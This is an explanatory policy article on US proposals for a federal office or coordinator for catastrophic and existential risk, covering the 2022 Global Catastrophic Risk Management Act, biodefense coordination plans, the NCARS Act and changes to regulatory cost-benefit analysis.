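# US proposals for a federal office or coordinator for catastrophic and existential risk

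## What US law already requires, and what a permanent office would add

Global catastrophic risks are dangers large enough to damage human civilization as a whole, such as nuclear war, a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 or the impact of a large asteroid. Many parts of the United States government work on some of these dangers, but no federal body is responsible for all of them. Former officials, researchers and members of Congress have proposed ways to fill this gap. Some want a permanent office, while others would accept a coordinator, an official who aligns several agencies' work without commanding them.

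In 2022, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, described how federal agencies divide this work. The Department of Health and Human Services prepares for pandemics. NASA tracks asteroids and studies ways to deflect them. The State Department works on arms control for weapons of mass destruction, and the Pentagon is building up expertise on emerging technologies. Carson and Rogers wrote in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security* that these efforts differ in priorities, resources and urgency, and that nobody had ever produced a coordinated assessment of all the risks or a plan for dealing with them. Their article urged Congress to pass a particular bill, and it cited no survey of earlier federal assessments to support the claim that nobody had done this before. Their account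 of the divided work is easier to check, because the version of the bill that Congress passed that December listed sixteen departments, agencies and offices whose people would need to take part.

When responsibility is split by hazard, an agency has little reason to ask whether the next dollar would do more good against a different hazard. Several of the hazards would also have similar effects, such as the loss of electric power or food supplies across much of the country, and no single-hazard program is responsible for preparing for those effects.

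The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act), part of that year's defense authorization law, defines the two central terms. The definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction." Global catastrophic risk is broader, covering the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale." The bill behind the Act also covered events that would "destroy" civilization. The final text dropped that word, but this makes little practical difference because anything that destroyed civilization would also harm it, and the term as generally used covers both.

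The Act's examples include nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet strikes, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. The list does not include artificial intelligence by name, but the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs mentioned the abuse of AI as a potential emerging risk in its report *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022).

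### The federal offices involved

The Executive Office of the President consists of the offices that serve the president directly. Within it, the National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for national security policy and its supporting staff. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the president's budget and sets management rules for agencies. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology. Outside the Executive Office, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a cabinet department responsible for work including border control, cybersecurity and disaster relief. Its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) leads federal disaster planning and aid.

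Staff at the NSC, OMB or OSTP can approach a cabinet department on the president's behalf. The Secretary of Homeland Security is in a weaker position, with no general power to direct other cabinet secretaries, such as those of Defense, State or Energy. FEMA practices all-hazards planning, which means preparing for many kinds of disaster through one set of institutions and capabilities. But it usually deals with hurricanes, floods and earthquakes, which strike one region and leave the rest of the country able to help.

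### From the 2022 bill to the 2022 Act

Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on June 23, 2022. His main partner was Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, on which Portman was the senior Republican. The bill's official title began "To establish an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk," and supporters treated that committee as its central provision. In the Senate committee's press release, *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, the two senators said the interagency committee would assess the risks and then judge whether the government's plans for its own survival were adequate. The Federation of American Scientists, in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, welcomed an interagency body as the "first critical step towards a national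 preparedness plan."

In early July 2022, Representative Mark Green of Tennessee drafted an amendment to the House defense bill proposing the same committee and co-chairs (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54*, 2022). Representatives Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a companion bill. Congress Docket's tracking page, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, dates that bill to July 28 and shows no step beyond referral to the Foreign Affairs and the Transportation and Infrastructure committees.

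The Senate committee approved S. 4488 by voice vote on August 3, after adopting a substitute text from Portman and Senator Alex Padilla of California. The reported bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), contains both texts. The substitute required the assessment every ten years instead of once and enlarged the interagency committee, but it loosened the planning requirements. The original bill gave the president one year to write a strategy for protecting civilians and another 90 days to issue a plan for carrying it out. The substitute replaced the strategy with an annex to existing federal plans, set no deadline for the annex and dropped the implementation plan.

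On September 28, Portman offered the approved text as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The amendment still included the interagency committee and the two co-chairs (Congressional Record, 2022). The House passed the final defense bill by 350 votes to 80 on December 8, the Senate passed it unchanged by 83 to 11 on December 15, and President Biden signed it on December 23, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA*. The final text has no interagency committee, so negotiators must have removed it between September 28 and December 8.

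No known public record shows who removed the committee or why. The negotiators' official commentary, the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022), covers the catastrophic risk provisions in the same paragraph as many other homeland security sections. It says only that both chambers had proposed changes in this area and that the agreement took the House's provisions "with modifying amendments." The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs issued its report on S. 4488 on December 13, five days after the House vote. That report still described a bill centered on an interagency committee, so it is misleading as a guide to the enacted law. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group that works on these risks in Spanish-speaking countries, also linked to the original bill in its English summary of the new law,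 and a reader had to point out that responsibility had since moved from the president to Homeland Security.

The main differences between the bill as the Senate committee reported it and the law are these:

| Subject | S. 4488 as reported | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The president, with support from an interagency committee | The Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator |
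| Who leads the committee | Two co-chairs: a senior representative of the president and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience | No committee |
| Who takes part | Representatives of 32 named officials | Designees of 28 named officials |
| Timing of the assessment | Within one year, then every ten years | The same |
| Forecast of whether risk will rise or fall | Next 30 years | Next 10 years |
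| Review of intelligence and early warning systems | Required | Absent |
| Report on continuity of government | Due 180 days after the assessment | Absent |
| Openness | Unclassified assessment and public strategy, with classified annexes allowed | No rule |
| Leader of the exercise | DHS, in coordination with the committee | The FEMA Administrator |
| Limits on authority | FEMA's existing powers stay as they are | The same, and the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports |

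The change of leadership matters most, because a co-chair who represented the president could have called on any department in the president's name. Under section 822 of the Act, the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator instead "coordinate an assessment" with people whom other departments choose to send. Section 825 bars reading the Act as granting stronger powers. Its exception is drafted a little too narrowly, since it covers assessments and reports but does not mention the annex that section 824 requires the Secretary to produce.

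Congress also changed the list of participants, adding the Secretary of Transportation and dropping the chair of the Federal Reserve, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Intelligence Council. The council is the intelligence community's center for long-range analysis, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had relied on its 2021 *Global Trends* report to explain why the country needed the bill. The Secretary may still invite the intelligence agencies as "other stakeholders," but Congress also dropped the review of early warning systems, so the Act gives intelligence officers no specific task.

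Continuity of government means the arrangements that keep constitutional government and essential services running after a disaster kills leaders or makes buildings and networks unusable. The reported bill required the president to review those arrangements against the newly assessed risks, identify gaps in technology, propose a budget for closing the shortfall and involve senior leaders more in exercises. The Act contains neither this review nor a substitute for it. Carson and Rogers called such planning the nation's "last line of defense" and counted the review as one of the bill's two critical steps.

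The committee that was never created would have had no director, no staff of its own and no power over anyone's budget, and its members would have been delegates with other jobs, so it would not have been an early form of a permanent office. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected no effect on direct spending but did not estimate what agencies would need from annual appropriations. A committee representing 32 officials might also have made it less clear who was responsible, whereas the Act leaves Congress with two identifiable people to question.

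### What the Act demands

The central duty is an assessment. The Secretary had to send it to Congress within a year of December 23, 2022, and must send a new one every ten years after that. The recipients are two Senate committees (Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Armed Services) and two House committees (Transportation and Infrastructure, and Armed Services). As the U.S. Code sets it out, each report must contain:

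- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences kept separate;
- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates for each where these are feasible and credible, and a statement of the uncertainties;
- a full list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones;
- explanations for specialists and for lay readers of what drives each risk;
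- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risks, and of how research, money or new powers could help;
- a forecast, in words and in numbers, of whether and why the risk will change significantly over the next ten years;
- proposals for better assessment in future, and any legislation needed to support it.

This list is demanding because few of these catastrophes have any modern precedent, so estimates must rest heavily on expert judgment. The drafters allowed for that in the wording on feasibility and uncertainty. DHS has published a first assessment, as Pielke noted in *Global Existential Risks*.

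A second group of duties concerns domestic disaster response. The Secretary must add an annex to each of the Federal Interagency Operational Plans, which describe how federal agencies work together in an emergency. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, which the Act defines as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. It must also cover work with states, tribes, companies and charities, include relief agreements with allied countries, and promote "non-reliance on government relief," so that households and towns can manage alone for a time.

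Planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are badly hit or barely working, and that the emergency exceeds what those governments can handle under ordinary disaster law. They must also assume that the armed forces are fighting elsewhere or for some other reason cannot help much. These assumptions, more than the Act's loose definition of a "catastrophic incident," focus the plans on extreme disasters. The definition covers any disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, so a very bad hurricane could meet it.

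Once the annex exists, the FEMA Administrator has one year to lead an exercise, and a report to Congress on its lessons is due within a further year. The Secretary must also recommend to Congress what else the country should do to prepare and what new powers agencies might need. However, the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the annex itself, so a department that never finished it would never miss the later deadlines. The Act also doesn't authorize any money or staff for the work.

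The Act also doesn't require anyone to make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales overstates the law when it says that it orders action on prevention, preparation and resilience and calls for a comprehensive plan to mitigate risk. The proposals for new legislation in the assessment concern better assessment, while the annex, the exercise and the remaining recommendations concern readiness and help for people after a disaster. The Secretary could discuss prevention under "other matters," but the task of prevention stays with the agencies responsible for individual hazards. As of May 2026, the duty to coordinate an assessment was still in the U.S. Code (*Assessment of global catastrophic risk*).

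### What a standing body could add

A permanent office or coordinator could add to what the Act requires in six areas: continuous assessment, warning, coordination, budget influence, planning and reporting to Congress. Congress could achieve parts of several of these by amending the Act, for instance to shorten the cycle or set a date for the annex. The argument for a separate body is that, with no competing duties, it would do the work more reliably than a department that also polices the border and responds to hurricanes. The argument against is that a new office would add another participant to a field that already has many, and that without real powers it would only write reports.

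A permanent office would assess risks continuously instead of once a decade. Under the Act, each report looks ten years ahead and the next one comes ten years later, so by the end of the cycle the government would be relying on a forecast that had almost expired. That may be adequate for supervolcanic eruptions, whose likelihood barely changes in a human lifetime, but it is a poor fit for biotechnology or AI. A permanent staff could revise its estimates as evidence came in and keep the same methods from one edition to the next, so readers could tell whether a risk had actually risen.

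Warning means alerting the president when a danger has become more pressing, which is a separate job from ranking dangers over decades in an assessment. It depends on regular access to intelligence and scientific monitoring, and on someone whose duty is to report bad news to superiors. The reported bill would at least have tested whether the existing warning systems work, but the Act leaves warning to whichever agency monitors the hazard.

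Coordination under the Act goes only as far as producing documents. A standing body could also decide which agency leads on a danger that no single agency clearly covers, find needed work that nobody is doing, and check whether agencies have kept their promises. How much of this it could achieve would depend on whether other departments believed its head spoke for the president.

The Act provides no influence over budgets. A weak form of influence would be advising OMB while it assembles the president's budget. A much stronger form is budget certification, which lets a coordinator declare an agency's budget request adequate or inadequate before it goes to the president. An agency can fairly easily ignore a report that it has neglected some danger, but an official finding that its budget request was inadequate would be harder to dismiss.

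In planning, a standing body could keep the annexes up to date and make sure agencies correct the faults that exercises expose. It could also prepare a joint plan for prevention and review whether the government itself would survive a catastrophe, both of which the Act omits.

Current law requires one assessment to Congress every ten years, plus a report after an exercise that has no fixed date. A permanent office could report every year on the risks, the money spent and the recommendations that agencies had not carried out. The same four committees would then have a regular occasion to question an official who worked only on this subject.

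## The main proposals: where the office would sit and what it could do

Most proposals for a federal body on catastrophic risk would put it in the White House, usually on the NSC staff. They differ much more over scope. Those that cover many kinds of catastrophe tend to be brief, with little on powers or money. The detailed ones, with deadlines, budget rules and reporting duties, cover only biological threats or only natural hazards.

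### A National Warning Office

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, both former NSC officials, proposed a National Warning Office in their 2017 book *Warnings*, which is about experts whose warnings went unheeded, or "Cassandras". According to Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review for a National Defense University journal, the office would sit in the White House and act as the agencies' common point of contact for spotting coming disasters.

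The book examines seven possible catastrophes: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts, artificial intelligence, internet-connected devices and genetic modification. Clarke and Eddy recommend monitoring these dangers, hedging against them, reducing their effects and preventing them where possible. They also want a communications campaign to win over reluctant officials, the people who control budgets, the public and other countries. Garber does not mention any power for the office to make an agency do any of this.

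An office like this would receive far more warnings than it could act on, so it would need a way to choose. Clarke and Eddy offer a "Cassandra coefficient," a list of 24 factors that an analyst weighs by judgment, with no formula for combining them. Garber lists six of the factors:

- the event has never happened before;
- responsibility for acting is spread over many people;
- too many other matters compete for attention;
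- the decision-makers lack the expertise to follow the evidence;
- the person giving the warning is hard to like;
- the warning rests on incomplete data, because the expert hurried to issue it.

Most of these factors help explain why officials ignore a warning but give little evidence of whether it is correct. Staff could therefore use a high score to find neglected dangers, but not to estimate their probability or the damage they would cause.

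At a public event covered by MIT News in *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke also described a test of quality: a Cassandra must be a recognized expert who works from data and has invited other experts to prove the data wrong. This test would screen out cranks, but it would not settle how much a country should spend on a danger that nobody can rule out. Asked at the event to rank the threats, Clarke emphasized sea level rise and said that the oceans could rise by 6 to 9 meters by 2050 or 2075. The main projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are for about one meter or less by 2100, so a warning office with Clarke's instincts would have given a leading place to a forecast that most specialists consider far too high. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a blog post, found that Clarke and his co-author were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate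 but had not convincingly explained how they did it. The lack of a clear explanation matters more in an office than in a book, because an office has to teach its methods to new staff.

Garber's main objection is that Clarke and Eddy give no guidance on how to weigh their seven dangers against the threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Hostile states already take up most of senior national security officials' time, and Garber doubts that much is left for pandemics or rising seas, let alone asteroids. He adds that agencies such as NASA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already employ people who understand these dangers but lack the money to respond to them. If he is right, an office that only issued warnings would not fix the main problem, which is a shortage of attention and funding.

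The objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out a warning office, because ranking every danger to the country is a job for the NSC as a whole. The NSC has tried to do this. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, note that past administrations used an agreed interagency method to set priorities among national security risks and steer resources toward them. These efforts often came late in an administration, leaving less opportunity to act on the results. A National Warning Office would depend on such a ranking, because without one the president's staff would have no basis for deciding whether a warning should displace their existing work.

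### Broader White House planning after COVID-19

In October 2020, two weeks before the presidential election, the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington research group, asked the next administration for a single White House strategy on "strategic security risks," covering biological, climate and nuclear threats. According to a press release from the Center for Climate and Security, *The Council on Strategic Risks Offers Recommendations for the Next U.S. Administration* (2020), the strategy would bring planning for all three into the regular process by which agencies agree on policy. It would also pair analysts at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies with diplomats and development workers abroad, who may notice trouble early.

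The full document is four pages long and sorts its proposals by time, including steps for the first 100 days and the first year, according to PreventionWeb's *Confronting systemic security risks proposals for the next U.S. administration* (2020). It mainly proposes a strategy, with no new office to maintain it. A president could easily adopt the strategy because it doesn't need Congress, but the next president could drop it just as easily. The document also covers only three threats and leaves out asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI, which a body for catastrophic risk as a whole would have to consider.

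*A Pandemic Isn't the Only Kind of "Catastrophic Risk"*, a 2021 essay in Just Security, proposed that President Biden add NSC teams for a broader range of catastrophic risks. He had already restored the NSC's pandemic team, which the first Trump administration had dismantled. Together the teams would compare threats and study their human, social and environmental harms as well as the economic and military ones. Congress ordered a similar all-risk assessment the following year, but from the Department of Homeland Security instead of the president's own staff.

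The essay's most original suggestion was a stress test for the country. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed the Federal Reserve to test how banks would cope with a collapsing economy, a jump in unemployment and frozen debt markets. A bank without enough capital to survive has to build up its reserves. The essay proposed that the administration gather federal agencies, states, cities, hospitals, financial institutions and large companies, and ask how each would handle a bioterrorist attack, another pandemic or a nuclear accident. Planners could then find weak points, such as fragile food supply chains, before a disaster.

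The comparison with banks is imperfect because participation in the national test would be voluntary. The Federal Reserve's tests change behavior because a bank that fails must correct the problem, while a hospital that found a ventilator shortage would not have to fix it. Preparations can also disappear quickly when nobody protects their funding, as an example in the same essay shows. In 2006 California announced that it would stockpile 50 million N95 respirators, 2,400 portable ventilators and equipment for 21,000 extra hospital beds. Five years later, during a budget squeeze, the state cut the program to save about $6 million from a budget of $129 billion. California lacked someone with enough influence over the budget to defend a small expense with distant benefits. Another stress test would not have helped, because the state had already identified the need and bought supplies.

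*Just Security* also called on Congress to create a COVID-19 commission modeled on the 9/11 Commission. The 9/11 Commission had ten members, five chosen by each party and none serving in government, and it could compel witnesses to testify. Lawmakers eventually enacted most of its recommendations. Such a commission is good at building support for reform after a disaster, but it closes after delivering its report, so it could not have replaced a permanent office, though it could have recommended one.

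The Federation of American Scientists supported the interagency committee in the 2022 bill and wanted it to keep the government's plans up to date and test them regularly. The federation's later work moved toward individual hazards. *Bold Global Security Policy for 2025 and Beyond* collects its memos for the incoming administration on subjects such as respirator stockpiles, disaster policy, land-based nuclear missiles and launch notifications with China. None of the memos proposes an office for all catastrophic risks. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, also from the federation, proposes enlarging an existing center in the Commerce Department, but only for AI. Single-hazard proposals may be more common because specialists can usually turn a problem within one field into a specific request to a specific official.

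### Two detailed plans for biological threats

The most complete designs for a White House coordinator come from biodefense, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. Their scope is much too narrow for catastrophic risk as a whole, but they are useful models because many agencies share responsibility in both fields.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and members of Congress, has changed its recommendation over the years about who should lead federal biodefense, starting with the vice president. *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, describes how the panel's leaders, former senator Joseph Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, presented this plan to the Senate. They argued that biodefense needed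 the political weight of the vice president's office to produce a national policy and simplify funding. The commission's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) kept the vice president in charge and added a deputy on the NSC staff to handle daily policy.

In its *National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense changed its choice of leader. It recommended that Congress amend the National Security Act of 1947 to make the National Security Advisor, who runs the NSC staff, the head of national biodefense. A new Deputy National Security Advisor would do the daily work, supported by a permanent NSC directorate. The Commission chose the White House because, it wrote, "One federal department cannot tell other departments and agencies what to do." It counted 15 departments, nine independent agencies and the Smithsonian Institution with some responsibility for biodefense.

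Each choice of leader has a drawback. A vice president has high standing but may have little interest in the subject, and the next one may have less. The National Security Advisor controls the meetings where agencies settle their disputes, but wars and crises occupy that official more than any other, which is the problem Garber identified. The Commission's deputy, a senior official with no other job, partly solves this. A deputy for catastrophic risk could work the same way, though disputes between cabinet secretaries would still have to go up to someone busier.

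Under the Commission's plan, the National Security Advisor would set priorities for the agencies, arrange at least one national exercise a year, and issue a government-wide review after every large biological event. Every four years the White House would review the work of all the agencies involved and send Congress an updated strategy with a plan for carrying it out. The Commission also wanted annual threat briefings for Congress, where it counted 32 committees with authority to oversee some part of biodefense. Other White House offices would keep separate roles; OSTP, for instance, would coordinate research looking at least ten years ahead.

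The National Security Advisor would guide agencies as they prepared their biodefense budget requests and would work with OMB on a single annual submission. One senior OMB official would manage the whole biodefense portfolio. Agencies would have to show how each request supported the national strategy. They would also estimate what they needed, and OMB would send those estimates to Congress with the president's budget and add a spending plan covering at least five years. No one could formally declare a request inadequate, as budget certification would allow, but Congress could compare what the agencies said they needed with what the president asked for, and a large gap would be embarrassing.

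Biodefense also shows how hard it would be to define the budget. OMB's first yearly analysis, submitted in January 2023, found that 16 departments and agencies had spent about $12 billion on biodefense in fiscal year 2022. Earlier outside estimates had been close to $6 billion a year, and in 2026 another group of experts used a baseline of more than $30 billion. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in spending, but much of it probably comes from different definitions. The Commission complained that OMB, Congress and private groups did not share one. An office for catastrophic risk would have a harder time, because it would have to decide, for example, whether a nuclear submarine counts as spending to prevent nuclear war, a choice that could change the total by many billions of dollars.

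The group that used the $30 billion baseline was a CSIS working group on biodefense. Its report, published in February 2026, proposes a White House Office of Biopreparedness. Friedrichs (2026), in *American Biodefense*, describes the office as a senior directorate inside the NSC with "budget integration authority" over federal biopreparedness programs. The office would:

- give Congress one plan for national investment in biodefense;
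- review the country's vaccines, drugs and other medical defenses every year;
- write a strategy for medical supply chains and oversee its implementation;
- coordinate the agencies' monitoring of disease outbreaks;
- coordinate response and recovery when an outbreak occurs.

The working group compares the coordinator's budget authority to that of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, whose head assembles a combined budget for the intelligence agencies. This would be a strong power, because the coordinator would help write the agencies' budgets instead of commenting on them afterward. But the Director of National Intelligence has this authority by law, and NSC directorates normally have no legal powers of their own. Congress would probably have to pass a law giving a biopreparedness office similar authority, and would have to persuade the departments of health, defense and agriculture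 to accept it.

The working group had a reason to ask for budget power. Every administration since 1996 has published a strategy or plan for biological threats, but Friedrichs and the other signatories found that Congress had never fully funded one and no administration had fully carried one out. The president's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut existing biodefense funding by about 11 percent. Another strategy from an office without influence over money would probably not be fully funded or carried out either.

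In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, Al Mauroni, a commentator on weapons of mass destruction policy, liked many of the group's ideas but saw almost no chance that the government would adopt them. He also thought the report's praise for the first Trump administration came close to pandering.

Recent events make it harder to say where in the White House a new office would be safest. In December 2022, Congress passed a law creating an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, separate from the NSC. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the pandemic office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and none from mid-2025. The administration later staffed it with one health official and placed a second biosecurity specialist at the NSC. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* gives the administration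 some credit for moving pandemic work into the NSC, because the separate office had split that work from the rest of biodefense. The Commission had also criticized this split. But the Atlantic Council found that cuts to the NSC staff had left fewer people to do the combined work.

Offices within the NSC were not secure either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House also closed an NSC unit for health security, and that the pandemic office became active again only when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. The working group's proposed office would also be part of the NSC staff, which would give it better access to other biodefense officials but little protection from a president who wanted a smaller staff.

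### The Chief Resilience Officer in the NCARS Act

The most fully drafted recent proposal is a bill before Congress. Representatives Scott Peters, a California Democrat, and María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced the House version, H.R. 9760, on July 16, 2026, according to U.S. Congress records. (Scott Peters is not Gary Peters, the senator who sponsored the 2022 catastrophic risk bill.) The U.S. Congress' *National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security Act of 2026* (2026), usually called NCARS, would require the president to name an NSC employee as Chief Resilience Officer within 120 days.

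This officer would coordinate federal work on resilience, which the bill defines as the ability to avoid, prepare for, withstand and recover from extreme weather and natural hazards that could harm national security. The officer would have two years to send the president and Congress a National Resilience Strategy and would update it every three years. Each edition would include a plan stating what every participating agency must do. The officer would publish drafts and give the public 60 days to comment. Within two years of each edition, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on whether agencies had followed the plan and whether it had worked.

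Under the bill, the officer would also set up working groups and ask agencies in writing to join them, and the head of each agency would have to agree within 60 days. Under the 2022 Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Homeland Security works with whomever the other departments send. But the NCARS bill would let agency heads decide, after consulting the officer, how many people and how much money their working groups needed, so a reluctant department could comply by sending one junior employee.

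An outside council of up to 24 members would advise the officer. Twelve would come from state, local, territorial and tribal governments, and eight from companies and nonprofit groups. The council would report to the president and Congress every three years on what help communities need. The officer would also have a year to create a public information service on adaptation, with local forecasts where practical and guidance on federal grants.

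The Chief Resilience Officer's powers would be weaker than some of the sponsors' language suggests. Sen. Chris Coons' office says the officer would "enforce the plan" (*Senators Coons, Murkowski, Representatives Peters, Salazar reintroduce bipartisan bill*, 2026), and Rep. Scott Peters' office describes "auditing" federal investments (*Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Under the House text, the officer would analyze spending, review agencies' methods for comparing costs and benefits, and recommend improvements. The officer could not block a project, change a budget request or penalize an agency that ignored the plan. The main pressure on agencies would come from the GAO's reports, which would appear up to two years after the strategy. The House text authorizes no money for the officer's staff.

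The job would also be temporary, because its legal basis would expire after ten years or when the GAO delivered its third assessment, whichever came first. Under the bill's schedule, the strategies would be due after about two, five and eight years, and the assessments after about four, seven and ten. The government would therefore produce three editions of the strategy before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law.

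The officer would not fill the gap in responsibility for catastrophic risk, mainly because the bill's scope is too narrow. Its definition of a natural hazard covers significant shifts in ecosystems and other environmental changes, with 15 examples that include sea level rise, drought, changes in temperature and wildfire. Nuclear war, pandemics and AI fall outside it. Earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes are not among the examples either, although Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, a Republican sponsor, mentioned earthquakes and volcanic activity in explaining her support. Because the definition uses the word "includes," an officer might argue for covering them, but all the examples concern gradual environmental change or its effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Endorsement of the National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security* (2026) also describes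 the bill as a response to extreme weather and other natural hazards.

The narrow scope has political advantages. Supporters range from the Union of Concerned Scientists and the World Wildlife Fund to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Taxpayers for Common Sense and several insurance groups, according to the Coons release. Many of them already pay for flood and fire damage, and the sponsors can cite a FEMA estimate that each dollar spent on resilience saves about six dollars when a disaster occurs. Advocates of an office for nuclear winter or engineered pandemics have no comparable record of yearly losses.

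Even so, the bill has moved slowly. Its sponsors introduced versions in 2022 and 2023, and BPC Action, the lobbying affiliate of the Bipartisan Policy Center, welcomed an earlier version, then titled the National Climate Adaptation and Resilience Strategy Act. The 2026 House title drops "climate" and adds "security." On July 20, 2026, Senators Chris Coons of Delaware, Murkowski and Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced the Senate version, S. 5035, under a slightly different name, the *National Coordination on Resilience for Security Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The Senate version went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which had approved the catastrophic risk bill four years earlier. The House version went to the Armed Services, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027,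 the sponsors will have to introduce it for a fourth time.

The same bill could create a coordinator for catastrophic risk if it defined the hazards more broadly. The coordinator would produce a strategy every three years instead of an assessment every ten, could require agencies to take part, and would face regular outside checks. The revised bill would still need money, and it would probably lose some supporters who backed it because of floods and fires.

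### Changing agencies' analysis instead of creating an office

In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (2022), the legal researcher Alasdair Phillips-Robins argues that the White House could make agencies consider extreme risks without creating a new office, by changing the rules under which they already work. He defines a catastrophic risk as a threat that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

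Under his proposal, the president would issue an executive order requiring each relevant agency to write an annual Catastrophic and Existential Risk Plan. Each plan would list the dangers in the agency's field, give expert estimates of their probability and size, and describe the uncertainties. It would also propose action by the agency, the wider government or Congress. Agencies would send their plans to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of OMB that reviews regulations. Nonbinding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of risks and discourage them from ignoring a danger just because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.

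The third element is an amendment to Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on how agencies should compare the costs and benefits of a proposed regulation. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory analysis that tried to estimate the value of preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or a disaster caused by hostile AI. If an analyst leaves out such a benefit, it counts as zero, and a rule that reduced the danger would appear to have only costs.

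Some scholars object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on these events, and they prefer the precautionary principle, which calls for strong action against an extreme threat even when its likelihood is unknown. Phillips-Robins replies that officials cannot avoid probabilities, because every choice, including doing nothing, assumes something about how likely the danger is. He also argues that the precautionary principle often gives no usable answer. In his example, a heart drug would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious flaw that the trials missed. A regulator who cared only about avoiding the worst outcome would have to reject it. Research on dangerous viruses might prevent a pandemic or cause one, so the principle could support either funding or banning it.

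This reply shows that officials have to bet, but not that the estimates they bet on are reliable. Phillips-Robins accepts that the estimates have limits and discusses two problems. One is the fat tail, where extreme outcomes are much more common than a normal bell curve would suggest. He cites an estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has a 90 percent chance of causing between two and five degrees Celsius of warming, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more. Warming above about six degrees is very unlikely if the probabilities follow a bell curve, but if they have a fat tail, the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1 percent. Scientists do not know which shape is right, and the expected damage depends heavily on the answer.

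The other problem is that a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can overwhelm everything else in the calculation. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. At that figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would be worth $600 million, and anyone who could invent a terrible enough scenario could justify almost any expense. Phillips-Robins answers that officials should still start with the numbers, but should be more skeptical of a claim as the promised benefit grows and support any such result with a persuasive argument in words.

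The plan's main attraction is that a president could adopt it without a new law or new money from Congress. It would also reach regulators who might never attend an NSC meeting. But Circular A-4 applies only to formal regulations, so it does not cover decisions such as which virus research to fund or how to store nuclear weapons safely. The annual plans would cover more ground, but Phillips-Robins notes that a similar planning requirement in the executive order that has governed regulatory review since 1993 has become largely routine. Agencies could treat a catastrophic risk plan the same way. He also does not describe an official who would combine the plans into one ranking, so the government might end up with many separate lists of dangers.

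White House guidance is also easy to reverse. In 2023 OMB proposed an update to Circular A-4. LawAI, the institute that published Phillips-Robins's paper, welcomed the proposal's attention to global effects and longer time periods, and suggested a change to help regulators identify existential risks. OMB issued a revised circular that November, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw it and restore the 2003 version.

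### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Location | Scope | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Warning Office, as described by Garber | White House | Any foreseeable disaster, with seven main examples | Identify dangers and alert agencies |
| Council on Strategic Risks, as described by the Center for Climate and Security | White House strategy, with no new office | Biological, climate and nuclear threats | Joint planning by agencies |
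| Just Security | Several NSC teams | A broad range of catastrophic risks | Compare risks, run exercises and voluntary stress tests |
| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | National Security Advisor and a new deputy, with a budget manager at OMB | Biological threats | Set priorities, guide budget requests, lead exercises and reviews |
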